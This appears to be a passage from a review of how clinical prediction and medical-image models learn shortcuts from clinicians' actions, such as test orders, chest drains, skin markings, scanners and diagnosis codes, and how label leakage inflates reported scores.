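Two models can have the same score and use quite different information, so the table does not show that full-record models mostly repeat what clinicians think. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues lean toward that conclusion when they write that critical elements of such models are "reflections and readouts of a clinician's expertise".

The lactate model scored 0.85 in the invented hospital because clinicians had ordered the test for 80 of the 100 septic patients and only 90 of the other 900. Suppose that 80 septic patients and 90 others also breathe fast. A model that has only the breathing rate then scores 0.85 as well. There are two quite different ways this could come about:

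- The fast breathers are exactly the patients with an order, because fast breathing is what prompted the clinicians to order the test. A model with both columns still scores 0.85.
- Fast breathing and orders are unrelated within each group. Then 64 of the septic patients have both, 32 have one and 4 have neither, while among the other 900 the numbers are 9, 162 and 729. A model with both columns scores 0.94.

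The separate scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires a model trained on both columns. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues couldn't train one because their database held no physiological measurements. Their result does support their more careful claim elsewhere that a full-record model should beat these scores before its developers claim it can guide clinicians. A score of 0.88 for death in hospital doesn't show that a model has learned more than the billing data could provide.

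### A study designed to prove the suspicion wrong

In 2026 researchers ran the opposite test on sepsis models. They hypothesized that these models mostly learn how intensively clinicians are treating a patient. On March 11, before they had access to any data, they registered four tests of this hypothesis, with pass marks. The main analysis used 65,241 adult intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, a research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

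All four tests went against the hypothesis. Biological features predicted the Sepsis-3 label with an AUROC of 0.901, and removing the features that reflect the intensity of care lowered the score by only 0.003. These results seriously weaken the claim that sepsis models rely mainly on clinicians' behavior. They are more credible because the researchers registered the tests in advance and so couldn't change the thresholds for passing after seeing the results.

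One of the four results was close to its threshold. The researchers had decided that care features on their own would need an AUROC above 0.70 to support the hypothesis. Their main model, a logistic regression, reached 0.660. A second model, which combines many small decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns, reached 0.729. If they had registered the tree model as the main one, the result would have supported the hypothesis. They were right to count the test as a failure, because registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the main model after seeing the results. But 0.70 is a conventional line between poor and adequate, with no particular meaning for patients, and even at 0.660 the care features alone put about two pairs in three in the right order.

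The setting also matters. Under the formula from Yang and colleagues, an order carries no signal when clinicians test everyone regardless of suspicion. Intensive care staff watch every patient closely and run many tests routinely, so the signal there should be among the weakest. Results might differ on a general ward, where a lactate test is unusual.

The result varied even among intensive care units. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 136,864 stays in the eICU database, which covers 208 American hospitals, removing the care features lowered performance by 0.076, almost thirty times as much as before. They suggest that the earlier, reassuring result may be specific to academic centers that treat very sick patients, and that the signal is larger in community hospitals. That may be so, but the analysis was exploratory, and pooling many hospitals could also explain the difference.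 Hospitals differ in how much they measure and record, and in how many of their patients have sepsis. A count of measurements could therefore improve predictions by indicating which hospital a patient is in, and so the local sepsis rate, without reflecting anyone's suspicion about that patient.

The 0.003 applies to the Sepsis-3 label, and the answer may differ for other definitions of sepsis. The researchers compared clinical definitions with the one that Medicare uses to grade hospitals. Of the patients who met either kind of definition, only about a third met both in MIMIC-IV, and about a fifth did in the multi-hospital data.

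### The same hospital with a different answer

Another group of researchers used MIMIC-IV but included 305,732 hospital admissions, only about a fifth of which involved intensive care. They trained one model on the pattern of tests and measurements that staff had ordered, one on the laboratory results and vital signs, and one on both:

| Outcome | Ordering patterns | Results and vital signs | Both |
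|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.888 |
| Sepsis | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.926 |

Here ordering patterns alone predicted sepsis with an AUROC of 0.912, far above the 0.660 and 0.729 from the intensive care study. Much of the difference probably comes from the mix of patients. Across a whole hospital, the number of tests easily separates intensive care patients from those in for a day of observation, but everyone in an intensive care unit has many tests. The two research teams also built their care features differently.

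The ordering model's sepsis score isn't simply due to overlap between its inputs and the label. When the researchers removed the flags for antimicrobial drugs, which help define sepsis, the score fell only from 0.913 to 0.897, though this check didn't cover cultures, which the label also depends on. The model of results and vital signs also lost 0.008, so it must have contained the flags too. A model described as "physiological" may therefore unintentionally include a clinician's decision.

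The accuracy of predictions from ordering patterns also depended little on chronic illness or on whether patients were admitted by day or night. The AUROC for sepsis was 0.918 among patients with no recorded chronic disease, 0.917 for night admissions and 0.909 for day admissions.

The last two columns help to reconcile the studies. Removing the ordering patterns from the sepsis model that uses both kinds of input lowers its score by 0.002, about the same as the 0.003 in the intensive care study. Removing the results and vital signs instead lowers it by just 0.014. The model can't have barely used both, so a small drop doesn't show that it barely used the input removed. The two kinds of input overlap so much that the model can use either in place of the other, as in the hospital where the patients who were breathing fast were the same people who had an order.

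The researchers also used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs, to estimate how much each kind of input contributed to the sepsis predictions of the model with both. Ordering patterns accounted for 18% to 41% of the total, depending on the group of patients. These shares are rough when inputs overlap, because the method has to split credit between inputs that provide the same information. They still suggest that a model can rely heavily on orders even when it doesn't need them.

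Models performed about the same whether they received events in sequence or only a summary. The researchers gave a recurrent neural network, which processes its inputs in sequence, the number of measurements in each four-hour block. The network matched the summary model for sepsis and kidney injury, and did slightly better for death (0.912 against 0.906) and slightly worse for readmission. It was fairly small, so the result may not hold for the large models that developers now train on entire sequences of record events.

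### The case for using the gaps

Many statisticians would treat all this as information about the patient rather than contamination. They call it *informative presence* when the existence of a measurement is evidence about the patient, and *informative missingness* when its absence is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) showed how strong the effect can be in 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. It compared the amount of data in their records with the anesthesiologists' rating of their general health, which runs from class 1 (healthy) to class 4 and above (illness that constantly threatens life). Patients in class 4 had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in class 1. A researcher who drops patients with thin records therefore drops mostly the healthier ones.

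Ignoring missing values can also damage a model. If a developer fills in each missing lactate with the average of the measured ones, that average will be high, because clinicians mostly measure lactate in people who look ill. Many patients who looked well will then be recorded with a sick person's lactate. A common remedy is to add a column that records whether the test was done, so that the model can treat "not measured" differently from "measured and average". This column contains the same care-process signal that the lactate model used, but here the developer has included it deliberately.

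Agniel and colleagues argue that the effects of care on the record should be used rather than treated as noise. They say the time of a 4 a.m. test reflects a physician's experience and intuition, which the record seldom contains in any other form. They cite earlier work in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. Developers have since built a warning system that uses this kind of signal and tested it in a trial. Agniel and colleagues also suggest uses other than early warning. For example, a researcher whose billing data lack test results could guess which results were abnormal by looking for tests that doctors soon repeated.

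The second MIMIC-IV group found a modest use of this kind. They gave each prediction a set of possible answers meant to include the true one 90% of the time. With one cut-off for everybody, the sepsis sets met that target on average, but they included the true answer 99% of the time for the quarter of patients with the fewest orders and 75% of the time for the quarter with the most. A separate cut-off for each quarter brought all four close to 90%. The ordering pattern helped by showing which predictions were less reliable, which it could do without revealing an unsuspected illness.

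A model that relies on these signals depends on the habits of the place where it was trained. Agniel and colleagues acknowledge that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals it came from, and that such models need updating as practice changes. They note that payments for depression screening greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses, presumably without a matching change in how many people were depressed. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think local habits may explain why models so often need retraining when they are used at another hospital, since diseases work in much the same way everywhere but doctors' practices vary. A hospital can manage this problem by regularly retraining its model on its own patients, but this is harder for a company that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals.

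### What removing features can establish

A company in that position might delete the care-process columns and train the model again. If the score falls a lot, as it did in the eICU data, those columns held information that the rest of the record lacked. The drop doesn't show whether that information was, for example, a nurse's worry or the identity of the hospital.

If removing the order columns and retraining the model hardly changes its score, the developer can ship the version without those columns and lose almost nothing. But the original version may still be unsafe. In the hospital where the patients breathing fast are exactly those with an order, a model with both columns can put all its weight on the order and score 0.85. A model retrained without the order also scores 0.85. If both models run in the morning, when the patients are already breathing fast but nobody has ordered anything,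 the retrained model still scores 0.85, while the original scores 0.5. To find out which model a hospital has, its staff would need to change or blank the orders in the finished model's inputs, without retraining it.

Removing all information about orders is also difficult. A researcher can keep an order and discard its result, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues in effect did, but can't keep a result without revealing the order. A lactate of 1.1, for example, shows that someone ordered a lactate test. If a model's biological features include tests that clinicians order selectively, the pattern of missing values can still reveal which tests they ordered, even after the order columns are deleted. Restricting the model to measurements that every patient has on a fixed schedule would come closer to removing the signal, but would exclude most laboratory results.

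Deleting columns also doesn't change when the predictions are made. Even if a model uses only pulse, temperature and breathing, most of its score may come from the hours after the doctor has ordered cultures, when the patient is plainly ill. The 0.901 from biological features in MIMIC-IV therefore can't show how many septic patients a model would have flagged before anyone suspected sepsis. Measuring that requires truncating the data at a recognition proxy.

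## Medical-image experiments: scanners, chest drains and skin markings

Developers can try to remove clinicians' orders from a hospital record by deleting columns, but they can't do this with an X-ray. If a doctor has put a tube into the patient's chest, the tube appears in the image, and the choice of scanner affects how the whole image looks. A model that uses the image therefore also receives these signals about the patient's care.

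Researchers can come closer to showing what caused a model's answer when the model reads images. A doctor can photograph a mole, draw on the skin around it and photograph it again, but nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without an order for a blood test.

### Recognizing the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image network to detect pneumonia with images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept Indiana for external validation:

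| Training images | AUROC, new patients from the same source | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model that scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' patients together scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Those scores are about the same as those of the models trained at one hospital, so the extra training data doesn't explain the 0.931. The combined score is higher because pneumonia was much more common in one collection, where 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had that label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. If the test images had the same rates, then in nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate the 0.931, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other patient from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital.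 Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the small metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most other regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source.

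This shows only that a pneumonia model could use the hospital an image came from. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built training and test sets in which they controlled the link between hospital and disease. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the score on new patients from the two hospitals rose to 0.899, while the score in Indiana fell to 0.641. Reversing the rates gave 0.849 and 0.683. The sets differed by design only in where the sick patients came from, so the higher scores at the two hospitals are good evidence that the model used the hospital. The Indiana figures are much less precise, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

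A hospital's identity is a crude signal that partly reflects decisions about individual patients. Mount Sinai's patients may have been sicker, and its pneumonia labels were also looser, because the software that read the radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. But of the Mount Sinai images with a recorded scanner type, four in five came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. All the Indiana images came from outpatients.

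The same problem can arise inside one hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). The two areas used different brands of scanner, and the hospital had stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images afterwards. A model trained and used in a single hospital could therefore still predict pneumonia partly from where in the hospital the X-ray was taken.

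Zech and colleagues suggest that a pneumonia model might assign a higher risk to any portable X-ray, but they didn't test this. They also point out that a model that relies on common medical practice in this way might do well at other hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

### Hip fractures in matched patients

Some of the same researchers tested directly whether a model depended on care-process signals. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The images contained information on all 14 hospital variables they tested. A model could predict which scanner was used with an AUROC of 1.00, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79.

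The fracture model scored 0.78. To find out where that score came from, Badgeley and colleagues kept the model and the 207 test images with fractures as they were, and changed the patients they compared them with. At first they chose patients without fractures at random. Then they chose patients who resembled those with fractures in more and more respects:

| Patients without a fracture | AUROC |
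|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

If two patients are both 80, have both fallen and were X-rayed on the same machine, a radiologist who looks for a break in the bone can still tell which one has a fracture, but a model that relies on which machine was used can't. The model's score on fully matched patients is indistinguishable from chance. At the best threshold, it wrongly flagged 49 of the 209 randomly chosen patients without fractures, but 128 of the 204 fully matched ones.

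The step from 0.67 to 0.52 doesn't isolate the care-process signal. Patients' symptoms influence where staff send them, and matching on symptoms had already evened out the fracture rates on the two most-used scanners. If the researchers had matched on the hospital variables first, those variables would probably have accounted for more of the overall fall.

The model was also weak. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network that other developers had trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the output to ten numbers. This may have erased fine cracks, which would have left the model with little except the signals. The labels were imperfect too, because software had inferred them from clinicians' notes. The experiment shows that a model can reach 0.78 with almost no ability to detect fractures, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that hip fracture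 models generally work this way.

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip-fracture model that another team had built with emergency patients in Adelaide, and its score stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model first located the hip joint and then analysed it at much higher resolution. The result is some evidence that matching doesn't make the task unfairly hard for every model, though only limited evidence, because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on and fractures there were less closely tied to them.

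A model given only the hospital variables, which describe the care process, scored 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the images alone, and adding the images didn't improve it. A radiologist who uses an image model as a second opinion already knows that the patient fell and that the emergency doctor was worried. If the model's score reflects the same facts, the radiologist may count them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient's age, sex, body mass and symptoms as though the two were independent evidence. The combination scored 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss was small, but a doctor who trusts the image score too much could do worse.

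### Collapsed lungs that clinicians have already treated

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. Clinicians commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, often easier than the thin edge of the collapsed lung, and its presence means that somebody has already made the diagnosis.

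Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined an existing model trained on the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and the researchers scored the model on each group:

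| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already receiving treatment. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the patients for whom an alert would matter most. Zech and colleagues had warned of this danger: in an emergency department, such a model might clear a patient with a collapsed lung because there was no tube. (The three scores don't quite fit together. With the same comparison patients throughout, the two groups would average out at about 0.91, so the comparison patients probably differed.)

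Scoring subgroups shows where a model fails but is less good at showing why. Clinicians may leave a small pneumothorax untreated, and a small one is hard to see with or without a drain. The labels may also have been less accurate for the cases without drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the model to do better on the drain cases partly because those cases were well labelled and more numerous. In the same paper, a hip fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, a difference unrelated to treatment. Some of the gap between the pneumothorax model's scores, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without, could likewise arise because the cases without drains were harder to see.

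The cause makes little difference to a hospital that wants to find untreated patients, because 0.77 is the relevant score either way. It matters more to a developer who wants to repair the model. If the network relies on tubes, the developer needs to break the link between tubes and the label. If small pneumothoraces are hard to see, sharper images would help more.

*Hidden Stratification* also describes a way to find such groups without a radiologist labeling every image. The researchers took the network's internal representation of each pneumothorax case and used a standard algorithm to group the cases into clusters. Drains were present in 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The method worked much less well on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where the clusters hardly separated the groups the researchers cared about.

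*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) repeated the drain test on the NIH images and on CheXpert, another large public collection, and reported that performance fell when the test left out images with drains. The objection about small, untreated pneumothoraces also applies to this test.

### Ink around a mole

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole in purple ink before they cut it out. If a photograph is taken after that, the ink shows that the surgeon found the mole suspicious. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how the ink affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. They compared its output with and without the marks, using three sets of images, each of 130 moles and similar growths.

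The ink raised the network's estimated probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), this led the network to label significantly more harmless moles as cancer.

Comparing pictures of the same mole with and without skin markings removes the main doubt about the chest-drain experiments. Surgeons mark the moles that worry them, so marked moles might well look worse than unmarked ones. But marking the skin doesn't make a mole more malignant, so if the model's estimate is higher for the marked picture of the same mole, the mole itself can't be the reason.

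The comparison doesn't show why the network responds to ink. The likely reason is that ink appeared more often beside melanomas in its training images. A network might also react to a strong purple line because it resembles the irregular color of some melanomas, in which case the surgeons' suspicion would have played no part in its training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to count the marks in the training images or retrain the network without them. In either case, a dermatologist using the device can avoid the problem by photographing the skin before drawing on it.

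Whether the ink is a shortcut also depends on which patients the model is for. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that distinguishes melanomas that have grown into deeper skin from those that haven't. Its developers kept pictures with surgical marks, which they considered less of a problem because every growth in their collection needed removal, so there were no harmless moles for the network to misclassify as cancer. They acknowledge a theoretical risk that surgeons outline the more suspicious growths more often, which would make the marks a clue to the diagnosis again.

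### Why these designs are stronger than deleting columns

Winkler and colleagues changed the images, and Badgeley and colleagues changed the comparison patients, both without changing the model. Any change in the output therefore had to come from the model that a hospital would actually use. Researchers who delete columns from a hospital record and retrain test a different model.

Pairing is more convincing than matching because it holds everything about the patient constant, including things nobody recorded. Matching controls only for the variables that researchers have, and a short list can be misleading. Badgeley and colleagues' model still scored 0.76 after matching on age and sex alone, and would have seemed sound. Large public image collections often include age and sex but not the scanner or the department, so developers who rely on them can't run the full test.

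Pairing tests only one visible trace at a time. Researchers can photograph a mole before and after someone draws on it, but they can't ethically put a drain into a patient to see how a model's output changes. They also have to suspect a trace before they can test it, and the researchers at Mount Sinai had not planned to study images with black and white reversed.

### Creating a shortcut on purpose

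Researchers can avoid some of these limits by building the shortcut into the training data themselves. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize which of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a large hospital had heart failure. Most of their experiments concerned traits such as age and sex, but two relate to care-process signals.

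In one experiment, the researchers smoothed out noise in every X-ray, a common step in image processing, using a filter set to one of two slightly different strengths. The filter's strength matched the diagnosis perfectly in the training images but was unrelated to it in the test images. This is roughly what would happen if a hospital sent all its patients with suspected heart failure to one machine and everyone else to another, and then used the model somewhere with a single machine. The patients and X-rays were the same in every version of the experiment, so only the filter could explain a difference in the score.

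Without any link between filter and diagnosis, a network scored 0.82. The table shows what happened with the link, for three pairs of filters that were easier or harder to tell apart:

| How well a network could identify the filter (AUROC) | Heart failure, ordinary training | Heart failure, modified training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With ordinary training, the two more recognizable filters brought the network's performance down to chance. In the modified training, Jabbour and colleagues first trained the network on two large public collections of chest X-rays. Then they trained it to recognize pneumonia in their own patients, using images in which the filter was unrelated to pneumonia. Finally, they froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on the heart failure images with the misleading filter.

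The earlier layers of a network extract features from the image, and the last layer only weights them. A network trained to recognize pneumonia has features for signs such as fluid in the lungs, which also help with heart failure, but recognizing pneumonia gives it no need for a feature that measures the strength of the filter. When the earlier layers are frozen, retraining the last layer can't add one, though it can still use any trace of the filter that the existing features pick up. This may be why the scores in the first two rows improved but didn't return to 0.82.

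The method requires a related diagnosis that doesn't have the same problem. When Jabbour and colleagues linked the filter to pneumonia as well, a weak link did little damage, but a strong one removed most of the benefit for the two easier filters. This seriously limits the method in practice, because a hospital that takes portable X-rays of its sickest heart failure patients probably does the same for its sickest pneumonia patients.

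The other relevant experiment used pacemakers, the only treatment in the study. A network could recognize a pacemaker with an AUROC of 0.97. Jabbour and colleagues then arranged the training data so that every patient with heart failure had a pacemaker and nobody else did. The resulting model did no worse than one trained on balanced data. However, only about 5% of some 750 training patients had heart failure, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect and is at best weak evidence that the model ignored the pacemaker.

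Modified training raised the score in the pacemaker experiment from 0.55 to 0.86, but most of this gain may be unrelated to shortcuts. The score was already 0.81 when the researchers first trained the network on the public collections and then let every layer adapt to the skewed data. A network with fewer than 40 examples of heart failure would benefit from training on many more chest X-rays even if no patient had a pacemaker.

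### Newer models

The experiments on drains, ink and scanners date from 2018 to 2022, and image models have changed a good deal since then. Many developers now use *vision-language models*, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that good average accuracy on chest X-rays can still conceal a collapse in performance on particular diagnoses. Average scores therefore remain misleading for current models. The paper doesn't show that these models rely on drains, because the failure it describes affects whole diagnoses rather than a group within one diagnosis, such as untreated patients.

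The paper takes account of the older finding. Because many positive images in the NIH collection show patients after treatment, it treats the absolute detection rates there with caution and repeats its main test on a second collection, SIIM-ACR, in which a radiologist has outlined each pneumothorax. The outlines make the labels more reliable, but they show where the air is, not whether the patient already had a drain, so a high score on those images could still come partly from detecting drains.

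Outlines can also show whether a model responds to the right part of the picture. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) uses AI coding agents to build models to clinicians' specifications, including a "debiased" pneumothorax model. Its evaluation includes an external test on 2,201 SIIM-ACR images and a check against the areas where experts had marked the pneumothorax. A model that relied on drains would tend to fail that check unless the tube ran through the marked area. Developers evidently still see bias in pneumothorax models as a problem they have to design against. It is less certain whether the newest models share the weakness that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured, and finding out would take the same simple comparison of patients with and without a drain.

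## Re-analyses of published models: labels, diagnosis codes and prediction times

Most of the image experiments concerned signals in a model's inputs. A model's score could still mislead after a developer removed every drain, ink mark and lactate order from the inputs, because clinicians' decisions also help determine the label, and the score depends on which moments of a hospital stay the researchers use to test the model.

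### What a recorded diagnosis measures

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, found that a recorded diagnosis of stroke partly measures who seeks care and who gets tested. A hospital records a stroke only if the patient or a relative notices symptoms and seeks help, a doctor suspects a stroke, and an examination or scan supports the diagnosis. Any of these steps can fail when the stroke is mild.

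Suppose that 1,000 people who see doctors often and 1,000 people who rarely do each have 20 mild strokes in a year, and that doctors record 16 of them in the first group and 8 in the second. A model trained on these records would predict a risk of 1.6% for the first group and 0.8% for the second, although the true risk is 2% in both. A recent cancer screening would look like a risk factor for stroke, because people who see doctors more often also get more screenings. The model would pass internal validation and look well calibrated, but it would underestimate risk most for the people who get the least care.

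According to the systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, many models that identify current kidney disease use the same laboratory tests that doctors use to define or stage it, so their inputs and labels are nearly the same. Such a model can sort records automatically, but its high score is not evidence that it can predict the disease early.

### When sepsis begins

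A sepsis label needs an onset time as well as a yes or no, because researchers measure a model's lead time from that onset. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, compared the Sepsis-3 onset time with clinicians' judgment of when to start treatment. They wrote case descriptions from the records of eight patients with sepsis and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centers when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8).

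A model's alert four hours before Sepsis-3 onset is usually scored as early, but by the average in this survey, it would come three hours after clinicians would have wanted to treat the patient. Weissman and colleagues warn that using such predictions to prompt treatment could delay it.

The survey used only eight cases, though. Clinicians answering a survey also have fewer distractions than they would on a ward and may guess why the researchers picked a case, so the times they recommended are probably earlier than they would manage in practice. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that the label comes late than that the delay is seven hours.

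One reason the label can come late is that organ failure often shows up only in a blood test. Lam, Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of laboratory data missingness on sepsis diagnosis timeliness*, studied 5,985 patients with sepsis at two hospitals in San Diego, using the definition by which Medicare grades hospitals. They took the first culture or antibiotic as the moment of suspicion and checked whether the record showed organ failure before or after it. They also counted how many of five relevant blood tests were missing from the six hours before suspicion:

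| Where the patient was | Organ failure recorded after suspicion | Median delay | Tests missing if organ failure came first | Tests missing if suspicion came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 48.7% | 1.7 hours | 2.83 of 5 | 4.23 of 5 |
| General wards | 30.8% | 6.8 hours | 3.38 of 5 | 4.04 of 5 |
| Intensive care | 14.4% | 6.0 hours | 3.19 of 5 | 3.98 of 5 |

The link between missing tests and late organ failure is partly built into the definition. When organ failure shows only in blood tests, as kidney failure can, the database can't record its onset until someone orders a test. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether organs were already failing before the test, and some of these patients probably did get worse only later. But doctors often order the test because they suspect sepsis, so a model can get credit for predicting an "onset" that was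 recorded because a doctor already suspected it.

Five of the six researchers founded or work for Healcisio, a university start-up that sells decision-support tools. They plan a system that would order blood tests for high-risk patients before any clinician suspects sepsis. If it worked, the hospital would record many sepsis onsets earlier even though the patients were no different, and every other sepsis model there would appear to have a shorter lead time.

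Researchers can at least check how much a result depends on such a label. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends that they publish the code that builds the label and repeat the analysis with a different definition, such as one that leaves out antibiotics.

### Diagnosis codes

Hospitals assign each admission a set of codes from the *International Classification of Diseases*, largely for billing. The codes describe the whole stay, including how it ended. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well these codes alone predict death during the same stay. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, and 2.0% of these admissions ended in death.

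A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.976, and two models built from decision trees had 0.971 and 0.973. These scores are higher than those of published models that used the same database and much more of the record. Such high scores on a hard problem are a warning sign. *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* reports that a version of its intensive care model scored above 0.98 when data from after the outcome was deliberately left in to check the study's safeguards.

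The codes the models used explain the result. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and a palliative care encounter by 98. The tree models also relied heavily on palliative care, and on do-not-resuscitate orders. Brain death is a form of death, so a model that uses this code isn't predicting those patients' deaths.

One of the tree models also used a code for a scratched cornea considerably. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that a patient is probably stable if clinicians take the time to document something so minor. This is a guess, because their importance measure shows how much a code helped the model but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Heavily sedated patients, whose eyes may not close fully, are also known to get corneal injuries, so the code could equally have marked very sick people.

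Suppose a patient arrives on Monday with stomach pain, has a cardiac arrest on Thursday, moves to palliative care on Friday and dies on Saturday night. The hospital finalizes the diagnosis codes for all of this after the patient's death. If a developer includes those codes in the input to a model meant to make its prediction on Monday, the model uses information that nobody had yet. This is called temporal leakage, and the developer can remove it by using only the entries that were stored by the time of the prediction.

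The doctors made Friday's referral to palliative care only because they already thought the patient was likely to die, so it is also a care-process signal. Like the culture order on the ward, it stays in the frozen record for any later prediction, such as one made on Saturday morning.

In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023), Davis and colleagues argue that the usual "no time machine" rule, which keeps out any information from the future, is too simple and that label leakage is sometimes appropriate. They ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. For example, a model that makes a single prediction at admission can't use the referral, but one that runs every morning can. Whether the daily model should use it depends on whether the model is for planning beds or for finding patients whose decline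 no one has noticed.

Developers can easily misjudge when a code became available. Many hospitals flag conditions present on admission, but coders add the flag only after they have assigned the codes, so developers can't rely on it to select codes for a first-day prediction. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, provided nobody has edited them since, and would cover long-standing conditions such as diabetes. Ramadan and colleagues also recommend that every paper briefly state where each kind of input came from and when it became available.

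To find out how common the problem is, they went through studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, starting with the most cited from each year, until they had 100 that built prediction models. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome in the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes, which the documentation of both databases warns against. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, a study of how hospital data change over time, also predicts death in MIMIC-IV from the codes of the same admission.

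The review doesn't show how far the codes inflated the scores in those 37 studies, because Ramadan and colleagues didn't rebuild the models without them. A model that used mainly vital signs and a code for diabetes would have scored almost as well without the code. Ramadan and colleagues suspect the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but they say they have no evidence for this.

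### Notes that already contain the conclusion

Language models can now read doctors' and nurses' notes, which contain details missing from the rest of the record but also the doctor's conclusions. If a doctor writes at 1:10 that a patient probably has sepsis, a model that reads the note at 1:20 needs very little skill to make the same prediction.

*From Sentiment to Signal* raises this problem for research on the emotional tone of intensive care notes. A note about comfort-focused care, limits on treatment or support for a grieving family follows from a decision the staff have already made. A model that detects such language may predict death very accurately without having learned anything that could help the patient. The paper recommends checking that each note predates the prediction, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay. The drawback of excluding those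 hours is that a useful conflict between the notes and the patient's physiology is most likely to appear then.

Another approach is to change the label. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the example of a model that predicts death just as staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to stop treatment. It suggests counting either death or contact with palliative care as the outcome. The model then gets no credit for predictions made after that contact. But the label now includes a decision by clinicians, so a hospital that refers patients to palliative care sooner will seem to have more bad outcomes.

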